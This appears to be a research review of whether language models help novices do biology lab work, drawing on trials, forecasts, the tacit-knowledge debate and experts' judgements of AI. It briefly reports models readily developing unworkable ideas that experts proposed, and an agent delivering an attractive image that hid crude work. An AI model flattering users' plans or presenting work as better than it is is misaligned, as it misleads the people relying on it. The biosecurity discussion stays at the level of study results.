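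The model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so models may have cut novices' chances of success by three-quarters or more than doubled them. In absolute terms, the counts imply an interval from roughly 10 percentage points lower for the model group to 7 points higher. The trial is therefore good evidence that models did not enable a large share of novices to do this work in eight weeks, but it does little to show whether models doubled the small share who would succeed without them.

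After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that combines all five tasks. It assumes that AI's effects on the different tasks are related, so the many successes in growing cells can inform the estimates for tasks that few people completed. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all. The assumption may not hold here, because AI could help people follow a procedure but mislead them when they have to design something. In that case, the average would not accurately describe AI's effect on either kind of task.

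The trial was also easier than real-world work in some ways, since Active Site supplied the lab and materials and the novices never had to combine the tasks into one project. It was harder in others, since they had only 156 hours and could not study at home or ask a friend. Many were also still learning to use the models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. METR suggests that a trial might underestimate capability for this reason. The data give this idea little support, since people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not clearly more likely to grow the cells. That comparison isn't decisive, though, because people who are struggling may ask for more help.

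### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them.

| Median forecast for all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
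| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **−1.4 points** |

The virologists' forecasts amount to about 23 successes in the internet group and 31 in the model group, when the actual numbers were 5 and 4. The superforecasters' forecasts amount to about 6 and 12, so they were close for novices without models. The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the virologists and the superforecasters.

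The virologists' forecast for the model group was the furthest off, at about 35 points too high, but most of that error came from overestimating how many novices would succeed without the models. Their median for unaided novices was 23 points too high, which accounts for two-thirds of the error. The other third comes from the gap between their two medians, which reflects how much they expected the models to help. The 35-point error is therefore not enough to conclude that virologists overestimated AI more than anyone else.

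The sample as a whole mainly overestimated how much the models would help, whereas the virologists seem to have mainly overestimated how well novices would do unaided. The whole sample's median for the model group was about 22 percentage points too high. Only 5 of those points come from overestimating unaided novices, and about 16 come from expecting the models to help more than they did. The virologists' medians imply that models would raise the success rate by a third, while the whole sample's imply that models would more than double it.

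The surveyed virologists may have expected more from AI than the table suggests, because the difference between two medians is not the same as the median difference. For example, one virologist might predict 10% without models and 40% with them, another 30% and 35%, and a third 50% and 80%. The medians would be 30% and 40%, as in the real survey, a difference of 10 points. But two of these three virologists expect an uplift of 30 points, so the median expected uplift is 30 points.

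The differences between the groups may be due to chance. The virologists' forecasts did not differ significantly from everyone else's for either the model group (P = 0.065) or the internet group (P = 0.179). The superforecasters' forecasts did not differ significantly from those of the two expert groups combined. To test the ranking, the Forecasting Research Institute drew repeated random samples from its respondents. Superforecasters gave the lowest medians and virologists the highest in more than 75% of the samples. This gives the ranking some support, but 17 virologists are too few to establish how the profession would have answered.

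Superforecasters may have done well here because they are generally sceptical of dramatic results, and this result was undramatic. The same scepticism would have hurt them on the VCT, where the dates they forecast were years too late. Forecasting one trial more accurately does not show that they understand AI better than virologists do.

Like the virologists, Hong and colleagues expected too much of beginners. Their planning figures, 18.8% and 40.4%, were further from the actual results than the whole sample's medians, even though the team had consulted experts and run pilot tests. But they also expected novices to find growing cells much harder than they did. Biologists usually learn that skill from a mentor and regard it as tacit knowledge.

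Some of the forecasts were also better than they look. The whole sample forecast that 12% of unaided novices would succeed, which would have meant nine successes instead of five. Chance can easily produce that difference. The median forecasts also imply that models would roughly double the success rate, which is within the trial's confidence interval. The trial clearly contradicts only the forecasts for novices with models and the virologists' forecast for novices without them.

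Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after learning the results. They slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a human-caused outbreak, and most lowered their expectations for future trials. The median forecaster now expected 7% of the model group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% if it did so in 2030. Half of the forecasters answered between 6% and 7.5% for 2026.

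These forecasts are surprisingly close to the 2025 result. That success rate rests on four people, so it could easily have been several points higher or lower. Models also improved a great deal in the following year. The forecasters had seen one another's answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 65 independent forecasts would be.

### Novices at a computer

Models from the same period helped novices a great deal on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models.

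Ten participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. Over two months, they answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between using models and using the internet alone. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically spent hours on a single longer task, either with models or with the internet alone. Those with models could consult several and compare their answers.

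Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the odds ratio. Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology problem for which every participant received the central research paper, so a model had less to add.

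On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while expert virologists working without AI averaged 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without, and experts scored 31.0%. In molecular biology, however, experts scored 32.5% and novices with models scored 25.3%. These comparisons may overstate how well novices did relative to experts, because experts had at most 30 minutes per question, while the study was meant to give novices ample time.

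The VCT contains only questions that non-experts had failed to answer with a web search, so the internet-only group was bound to do badly on it. The results show that models can supply answers that a search does not, but probably overstate how much a model would help across all the questions a beginner might have. Much of the evidence also comes from only ten people, and some participants had experience testing models or writing prompts, which the average novice lacks.

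The UK AI Security Institute got a similar result when it asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol. Those with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice as much as novices with models. On LAB-Bench, an older set of biology questions, models alone scored 60.5% and novices with models scored 42.2%. Many novices would have done better by copying a strong model's answer every time. Most novices (83%) tried to check the models' answers, but checking helps little if you can't tell which answer is right. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

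The one exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic problems, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended problems. However, a few participants had found some of the exam's questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early, so leaked answers could explain part of the novices' lead.

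The novices were also badly overconfident, though less so with models. When they said they were 100% confident, those with models were right about 45% of the time and those without about 35%. For someone planning an experiment, a wrong answer held with total confidence may be worse than no answer, because it wastes weeks of work.

### How both results can hold

Refusals cannot explain why models helped less in the lab, since Active Site's models ran without safety filters. A more likely explanation is that a correct answer is enough to complete a computer-based task, but in the lab someone still has to carry out the procedure.

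Suppose a job has ten steps and an unaided novice has a 75% chance of getting through each one. The novice's chance of finishing is about 6%. A model that makes three of the steps certain and doesn't affect the rest raises that chance to about 13%. If the model also gives misleading advice at a fourth step, cutting the chance of getting through it to 40%, the chance of finishing falls back to about 7%. A test that covered only the three steps where the model was reliable would show novices improving from 75% to 100%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a large benefit on some steps can almost vanish from the final result.

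The studies also differed in how much the internet could help people without a model. Active Site's internet group could watch YouTube videos of people carrying out techniques, and more than half of the group learned to grow cells. In the computer study, many questions were chosen because a search would not answer them, so models could add much more.

The studies come closest to conflicting on DNA design. On an ABC-Bench computer task that involved designing DNA, novices averaged 0.78 out of 1 with models and 0.17 without. But in Active Site's lab study, access to models did not make novices more likely to choose the right materials for joining DNA. The ABC-Bench participants knew how to program and could use a model to write code that worked out the design. Active Site's novices mostly asked for the answer in a chat, and the models often got the sequence wrong. Because the tasks differed,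 this comparison cannot show how much the users' skills mattered, but it suggests that beginners who know how to work with models may get far more help from them than those who do not.

### Trials with newer models

Nobody seems to have published results from a wet-lab uplift trial with 2026 models. Active Site has a second study under way or recently finished. In a call for research fellows (MATS, *Active Site*), the organisation expects to have "a rich dataset from a new 2026 novice uplift study", including chat logs and notebooks, but the call includes no results. The best laboratory evidence on novices therefore concerns models that are well over a year old.

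Trials are slow compared with AI development. METR reports that preparing and running the 2025 trial took four people more than a year, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. Money was a smaller obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. METR proposes a large trial about every six months, with benchmarks to cover the releases in between. Repeated trials would also show whether uplift rises with benchmark scores, which a single trial cannot do.

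So far, the evidence on 2026 models comes from written work. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a trial in which people wrote virology protocols. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for people who used Mythos Preview as an agent. People assisted by Mythos Preview still made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those assisted by the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview clearly helped people write better protocols, but Active Site's results are a reason not to assume that they would succeed in the lab.

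Anthropic's later *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* goes further, stating that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning capabilities the person could not find anywhere else. The company based this judgement on its capability assessments, not on a wet-lab trial. The judgement could well be right, since Fable 5 is much stronger than the models of mid-2025, but nobody has published the measurement that would test it for novices.

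*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different objection, that trials should concentrate on experts rather than novices because experts will be the first to gain dangerous abilities from AI. Experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, and they already have the manual skills that novices lack. But they have less to gain on routine work, and there are far fewer of them. A trial could measure which effect is larger. METR expects trials of experts to be substantially harder to run, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

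## Whether hands-on skill limits what AI can contribute in the lab

Many biologists doubt that a chatbot can make much difference at the lab bench. They argue that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which text cannot convey, so a model that produces text would add little for someone without training. The Active Site trial, in which models did not help novices complete the core tasks, seems to support them. If they are right, models could keep improving on biology benchmarks without making novices much more capable of beneficial or harmful lab work.

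### Where the argument comes from

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can recognise a friend's face, for example, but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to find the friend in a crowd. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, explains that Polanyi thought scientists also rely on skills and standards they absorb from one another.

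The sociologist Harry Collins later divided tacit knowledge into kinds, and Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris applied his division to biology in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014). *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) used similar categories to predict where AI would help.

| Kind | What it is | Example | 2023 prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Knowledge that people could write down but usually don't | A small, unpublished change to a protocol | AI could lower this barrier |
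| Somatic | Bodily skill that each person has to practise | Muscle memory for using a pipette | AI may leave it largely untouched |
| Collective | Knowledge that emerges when different specialists work together | What a virologist and an engineer work out between them | AI could lower this barrier |

The social scientists Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley brought tacit knowledge into the debate about biological weapons. Vogel's *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* (2013) discusses a virus that researchers in New York built in 2002 from materials anyone could buy. Many people worried that terrorists could copy the published experiment. Vogel reports that the experiment worked only after the researchers had developed a "sense" of how one ingredient looked when it was ready. People without this sense failed to repeat the experiment, even with the written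 protocol and free access to the materials.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who collected oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, describes a Soviet factory in Kazakhstan that received detailed protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon but took five years to produce it. The scientists who had designed the weapon had to come and work beside the factory's staff, and adapting the process to the site took three of those years.

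Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that even perfect instructions from AI do not give people laboratory skills or teach them to adjust for local water, equipment and materials. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn through apprenticeship. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina writes in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) that AI makes knowledge easier to get but that physical lab work will remain necessary for the foreseeable future.

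### How much lab work depends on tacit knowledge

The historical cases involved unusually hard projects. The New York researchers were doing something new, and the Soviet factory was trying to produce a weapon on an industrial scale, so neither case shows how long a beginner needs to learn a common technique.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and four other SecureBio scientists argue that critics use "tacit knowledge" as a label for very different skills. They estimate that people can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. Learning to run a whole protocol and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They agree that this last skill is a real barrier for novices, but they believe that the simplest routes to misuse do not require it.

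Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would reject that last step. She argues that making a biological agent is only the first stage of making a weapon, and that each later stage requires different skills. So the two sides could agree about how quickly people learn to pipette and still disagree about risk.

Both sides also cite iGEM, an annual competition in which student teams engineer living cells. Jia and colleagues point out that 7,500 students compete each year and that even high-schoolers become competent quickly. Jefferson and colleagues stress that senior academics usually guide the teams and that students with biology training do most of the daily lab work. One student they quote gave up on the lab after a few weeks because there was not enough time to learn the basics. So iGEM is good evidence that young people can learn these skills from a teacher, but poor evidence about people without one.

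The Active Site trial is more useful here because nobody taught the participants any techniques. Olvera writes that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get pipetting right, and the trial's participants also struggled at first. So few passed the pipetting test that on the second day Hong and colleagues relaxed the standard for moving on to other tasks. By the end of the trial, though, 78% of the people without AI had met the original standard, and more than half had grown human cells. These results fit Jia and colleagues' estimate of weeks without supervision better than the idea that novices need an apprenticeship.

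Far fewer novices produced a virus, but participants had to grow cells successfully before they could attempt it, and the organisers released tasks at different times over the eight weeks. Hong and colleagues say they cannot separate a task's difficulty from these effects, so the result does not show that producing a virus takes more tacit skill.

Each side cites a past attack to support its view. In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) describe the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who had no scientific training but learned enough chemistry from the internet to build a bomb. They consider that work more complex than the techniques used with animal viruses. Olvera's counterexample is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had about $1 billion and its own microbiologists but harmed nobody when it tried to spread anthrax.

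Neither story is strong evidence. Breivik is known because he succeeded, and nobody knows how many others tried and gave up. Chemistry is also an imperfect guide to biology because, as Olvera notes, a trace of contamination is usually harmless in a chemical reaction, whereas a single stray bacterium can multiply and take over a culture. And Breivik had no language model, so if his success shows that a determined amateur can learn from written instructions, the internet could already supply them, which makes it harder to argue that AI adds to the danger.

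### What words and pictures can convey

Text can convey some kinds of tacit knowledge but not others. Weak tacit knowledge is unwritten only because nobody has bothered to write it down, or because the people who have it prefer to keep it to themselves. James Revill and Catherine Jefferson, who worked on biological weapons policy, argued well before ChatGPT, in a paper in circulation by 2014, that communications technology had partly eroded some kinds of tacit knowledge.

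Brent and McKelvey go much further and want analysts to drop the assumption that tacit knowledge protects the world from biological weapons. They propose breaking such knowledge down into separate capabilities and asking which ones a model can explain in words. In conversations with three models from 2024, they obtained what they judged to be accurate guidance for a difficult stage of producing a live virus. They concluded that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

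The conversations are evidence of what the models could explain, but they cannot establish uplift because nobody in the study carried out the instructions. The Active Site trial tested newer models by having people do the lab work, and found no clear benefit on the core tasks. Brent and McKelvey could object that students paid by the hour, with eight weeks and no homework, do not represent the motivated users they had in mind. That is a fair reason not to be reassured by the trial, but evidence that such users would succeed is still missing.

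Part of the dispute is about definitions. Brent and McKelvey no longer count knowledge as tacit once someone has put it into words. By this definition, text cannot convey tacit knowledge, so the question is how much is left after people have described everything they can. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks a great deal is left. She accuses analysts of reducing tacit knowledge to laboratory tips, when some of it is unconscious. A scientist may not realise that a habitual movement is essential to an experiment, and a colleague working alongside may also pick it up without noticing.

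Her criticism applies to some of the tests that developers use. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results on a multiple-choice test of "tacit knowledge and troubleshooting". The questions are meant to be obscure to outsiders, and answering some would normally mean tracking down a paper's authors. None of the models tested reached the experts' consensus score of 80%, but all beat 63%, the 80th percentile score for individual PhD experts. This is good evidence that models know many unwritten tips. But every question has an answer that someone could write down, so the test can measure only weak tacit knowledge.

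The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models can now help with troubleshooting over live video and audio, as well as text, and can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge. A model shown a dish of cells might detect a problem that a beginner would not think to mention. This might also help with the "sense" that Vogel describes, since part of it was visual, but nobody seems to have tested it.

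The Active Site trial gave little sign that uploading pictures helped. Both groups preferred YouTube, and Hong and colleagues suggest this may be because watching someone work is a better way to learn sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, than exchanging messages with a chatbot. If so, a beginner can pick up some tacit knowledge without a mentor, which weakens the traditional argument that a mentor is necessary. But the videos were already free online, so this doesn't show that AI adds much.

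The trial's results also fit poorly with the view that tacit knowledge is the main limit on AI. The model group had its biggest advantage in growing cells, which depends on touch and sight, and no advantage in joining DNA, which begins with a problem that anyone could solve at a computer. If tacit knowledge were the main limit, models should have helped most with tasks that people can work out on paper. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as signs that models modestly helped with tasks involving tacit knowledge. The differences on individual tasks could be due to chance, so this is only a hint. The researchers did not ignore the sceptics, though, since Vogel sat on the trial's advisory board.

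### Whether robots can replace the handwork

If a machine does the pipetting, the user's muscle memory no longer matters. Automation therefore threatens the part of the argument based on bodily (somatic) skill, which talking to a chatbot mostly doesn't affect.

People have long expected technology to reduce the need for hands-on skill in biology. In 2009 the political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye described synthetic biology, which aims to make living things easier to engineer, as "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". Jefferson and colleagues, who quote them, reply that engineers build aircraft from standard parts, but this does not mean that any member of the public can build and fly one. Standardisation removes the need for some skills but creates a need for others.

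Olvera describes a similar situation in today's automated labs, where drug companies run robots that reproduce many of an experienced scientist's small judgements, such as how fast to dispense a particular liquid. But experts have to calibrate each system for its task and recalibrate it for each new one. A model wrote working robot programs for the ABC-Bench researchers, but the procedure was routine and the model needed a person's help.

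Olvera expects this barrier to weaken. Even the most sceptical biosecurity experts she interviewed thought that general-purpose lab robots, guided by AI, could eventually make expertise much easier to transfer. So the sceptics' claim about handwork could be true now and become false later, even if Polanyi was right. Novices would not necessarily gain these abilities, because the companies that own the robots could refuse certain work. Olvera thinks legitimate automated labs would refuse it, but notes that the rules for them are not yet in place.

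### Whether novices can use good advice

Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, emphasises how hard it is to move from theory to practice. He told a reporter that producing a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. The Hindustan Times article explains that part of the difficulty is working out why a delicate experiment failed and changing the next attempt, which nobody learns to do from a textbook alone.

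Models' scores on the VCT show that they are good at one part of this skill, diagnosing a problem once it has been described. But experts wrote the test's descriptions, whereas a novice at the bench has to notice that something is wrong and then describe it. Imperiale's point therefore still applies to beginners, even though models can diagnose many of the failures he has in mind.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that a user who needs a model's help will not know when its advice is bad. Some evidence supports this concern. When experts proposed unworkable ideas to Anthropic's models, the models often readily developed them instead of suggesting alternatives. Biologists with PhDs wrote better protocols with the company's models than with the internet alone, but every protocol still contained an error that would have made the experiment fail.

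*Large language models and scientific discourse* (2026), which Collins co-wrote, describes a related weakness called "overshadowing". When one answer dominates what people have written about a subject, models may repeat it even after a small change to the question has made that answer nonsensical. In a lab, a model might recommend the standard procedure when the equipment or materials make it unsuitable, though the paper does not test this. One of its examples is a new variant of a well-known probability puzzle, on which people and models gave very different answers. The paper predicts that models will soon match people on it.

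Experiments provide feedback, which makes bad advice less of a barrier. If the cells die, the novice learns that something went wrong, even if not what. The problem also shrinks as models improve, because someone who can't check a model's answers is much worse off if a third of them are wrong than if one in a hundred is. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point therefore depends partly on how reliable models are today, and would apply less to a more accurate model even if the user's skills stayed the same.

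### The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis

The Active Site trial did not show whether novices failed because they lacked hands-on skill or because their plans were wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), from SecureBio and RAND, tried to find out by reading the participants' lab notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on the task of joining pieces of DNA.

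Participants first had to plan, by choosing the right pieces from a collection and a method that would join them, and then do the hands-on work. Planning required no manual skill, since all the necessary information was available on a computer.

Of the 77 people with models, 60 got as far as requesting materials. The original analysis recorded 56 of them as having requested the correct ones, but many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the correct ones, and later used the wrong ones. Because only 12 went on to succeed, the original analysis made it look as though almost everyone had a good plan and most then failed at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore classified people by what they used in their last attempt.

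| Stage reached | People with models |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used a workable combination in the last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore 12 out of 29 (41%), not 12 out of 56 (21%). The recount also changes where people appear to have failed. Of the 48 people who requested materials but did not succeed, 44 had failed after choosing their materials correctly, according to the original coding. In the new coding, only 17 failed with a workable plan, and the other 31 had a plan that could not have worked.

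The models' frequent errors about this part of the task help explain why so many plans were wrong. Bad advice contributed to the failures, so the trial's low success rate is a poor measure of how hard it is to learn laboratory skills. The recount also weakens the original finding that people with models were about as likely as the internet group to request the right materials, because a request for many pieces at once could count as correct.

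The trial also doesn't show that good advice would have raised everyone's chances to 41%. Most of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, and they were not a random sample of the 60. They may have been more able or more careful than the rest. The trial offers some support for this, since people in the internet group who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those with the wrong plan might have failed at the bench anyway, and say only that the rate "could be as high as 41%".

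If a perfect model had given the other 31 people workable plans and they had succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 13 more would have completed the task, for a total of 25. If their handwork had succeeded half as often, the total would have been about 18. The 41% is uncertain because it comes from only 29 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 59%.

Classifying participants by their last attempt may also hide failures of manual skill. A participant might have chosen the correct pieces, spoiled the sample through clumsiness, wrongly blamed the plan and switched to the wrong pieces. The recount would class this as a planning failure, although poor handwork caused it. If this happened often, manual skill mattered more than the recount suggests. The notebooks could probably show how many participants switched from a workable plan to an unworkable one.

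These figures also cover only the people with models, although the internet group did about as well on the same task. The same count for the internet group would show whether models caused the errors or whether beginners make them without AI too.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly written questions better. Joe Torres, who led the original trial, has said that newer models seem less likely to invent plausible but incorrect sequences. These improvements give good reason to expect more novices to reach the bench with a workable plan. They do not show that more would succeed there, because nobody has published a trial in which novices followed the newer models' advice in the lab.

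The researchers have a professional interest in the question. SecureBio and RAND both work on AI's risks to biosecurity, and SecureBio had published its attack on the "myth" of the tacit knowledge barrier nine days earlier. Nelly Mak is an author of both pieces. This interest does not make the counts wrong, and another team could check them against the notebooks, but it is a reason to be careful with the parts that depend on judgement, such as deciding which mistakes to blame on a model.

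A trial could directly separate the effect of planning from that of hands-on skill. Researchers could give a random half of the novices a correct written plan and have the others work one out with a model. If both groups succeeded equally often, bad plans would not be holding the second group back, and any failures would have to come from the work at the bench.

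## How scientists and programmers judge AI in their own fields

Biologists might misjudge AI because much of their work happens in a lab, where it is hard to test a chatbot fairly. Programmers and mathematicians can give a model a problem from their own work and read its answer within minutes. If they misjudge AI too, the difficulty of testing it in a lab cannot fully explain biologists' errors.

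An expert can be wrong about AI in three ways. Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a bug. She may misjudge the output, perhaps by accepting a fix that breaks something else. She may misjudge how much the model helped, believing it saved her an hour when writing the request and checking the answer took longer than fixing the bug herself would have. And she may misjudge what models will soon be able to do, wrongly assuming that next year's model will fail on the same kind of bug. She can make one of these errors without the others, since someone who reviews code well can still misjudge how long the review took.

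### Scientists' ratings of AI hypotheses

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked thousands of scientists to judge AI-generated ideas about their own research. They collected 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted online before peer review). About 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, and the rest in social science and chemistry. An AI model extracted the puzzle each paper set out to solve and its background, but left out the hypotheses. Twenty-six models then proposed hypotheses from this material alone.

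Each scientist received five of these hypotheses and rated them for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to adopt them. After discarding careless responses, Bao and colleagues had 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists.

Average ratings were near the middle of the scale in every field, and social science ideas scored lowest for novelty, feasibility and probability. Ordinary chat models tended to propose similar ideas to one another, while models that reason before answering covered a wider range. Every model was less likely than the scientists to propose a null hypothesis, a claim that two things are unrelated or that a treatment has no effect. Bao and colleagues think this is because scientists rarely publish failed experiments, so models have few to learn from.

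The scientists gave the AI's hypotheses middling ratings, but they did not rate other people's ideas in the same way, and five suggestions from a colleague might have scored no better. Nobody tested the hypotheses either, so a scientist who rated one as improbable could be wrong.

The study is also limited by the models it used. They came mostly from 2024 and 2025, 19 of the 26 ran without reasoning, several were small, and none came from Anthropic. The study is good evidence of what scientists thought of typical models from that period, but the "contemporary AI" in its title does not include the frontier models of late 2026.

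Scientists preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, and rated them as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. This could be vanity, or it could be sound judgement, because the scientists had presumably tested their own hypotheses and knew which ones the data supported.

Highly cited scientists were less willing than others to adopt the models' ideas, even though they rated the ideas' quality about the same. Bao and colleagues attribute this to dislike, but without ratings of human ideas it is hard to tell whether these scientists disliked AI's ideas in particular or other people's ideas in general. The effect was also small, at about a sixth of a point on the rating scale between the least and most cited scientists. Much of it came from social scientists, among whom the difference was about half a point, compared with about 0.06 among biologists. The study gives little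 reason to think that highly cited biologists are especially resistant to AI.

Bao and colleagues also asked models to rate the hypotheses. The correlation between the models' ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. But scientists often disagree with one another too, so a model that disagrees with one expert may agree with another. In peer reviews from 46 conferences, Bao and colleagues found that two reviewers comparing the same pair of papers preferred the same one only 61% of the time.

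### Grading AI on real work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* used a more demanding standard. One of the group's researchers gave AI products tasks from their own job and counted a task as completed only if the result was good enough to use. ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, copied part of an article to the publishing site Substack but handled the footnotes badly. Claude Opus 4.5 analysed some data and wrote a superficially acceptable article, but it had so many problems with style and accuracy that the researcher would rather have rewritten it from scratch.

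The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* includes a more striking example, from a benchmark of freelance projects, of work that looks better than it is. In a design job that included a bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no textures. A client who looked only at the picture would have overrated the work.

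Other studies in which experts graded AI's work found much better results. In 2025 OpenAI had experts compare the work of professionals and models on about 1,300 tasks from 44 occupations, and the leading models nearly matched the professionals, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17,000 evaluations of AI's work on text-based tasks from people in the relevant jobs, and found that performance was high and improving rapidly across a wide range of tasks.

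These findings conflict less with Epoch's than they seem to. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us*, point out that the tasks in such benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained. OpenAI's graders saw a finished task and decided whose version was better. A researcher at Epoch also has to decide which question deserves an article and which of twenty results belongs in the first paragraph. A model could win many of OpenAI's comparisons and still be unable to do that job. The Epoch test is weak evidence about how a current model would perform in a biology lab or a hospital, because it is one person's judgement of a few tasks and newer models have replaced the ones it used.

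None of these studies appears to have recorded what the experts expected before they saw the work, so the studies are better evidence about the models than about how well experts judge them. No one seems to have published a large survey in which mathematicians, physicians or chemists predicted a named model's score and had their predictions checked.

### Programmers who felt faster

In a 2025 trial, METR compared programmers' beliefs about AI with measurements. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task.

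In METR's study, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They thought it had made them 20% faster (Dubach, *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*). A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but felt to them like about 80. Experts METR asked to predict the result also greatly overestimated how much AI would help.

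The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. But even if tasks took only 2% longer with AI, the developers were wrong to think it had saved them a fifth of their time. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that experts can misjudge how much AI helps them than that AI slowed them down substantially.

The tools in that trial are now out of date. METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

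| Participants | Time taken when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same developers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero, so the new trial does not by itself show that AI saved time. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than these figures suggest. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. The trial therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that AI might have helped most.

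Agents also made it harder to measure how long tasks took. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it difficult to report the time a task had taken.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed up developers materially. That conclusion is plausible, but it relies partly on developers' belief that AI would have helped most on the missing tasks, and the first trial gives reason to doubt such beliefs.

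TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. If this difference is not due to chance, the developers could partly tell which tasks AI would help with most, even if they were bad at estimating how much time it would save. A biologist could likewise be right that a model is more useful for analysing data than for planning an experiment, but wrong about how useful it is for either.

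### Do experienced workers judge AI better?

Experience in a job might help people notice a model's mistakes, or it might make them slow to recognise what the model can do. The best evidence that workers' opinions differ by experience comes from a survey of about 9,700 Claude users in Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026). Respondents were asked what share of their work tasks AI could already do entirely on its own, and what share it would be able to do in 12 months.

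People with at least 15 years of experience rated AI's current abilities about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work did, but both groups expected about the same improvement over the next year.

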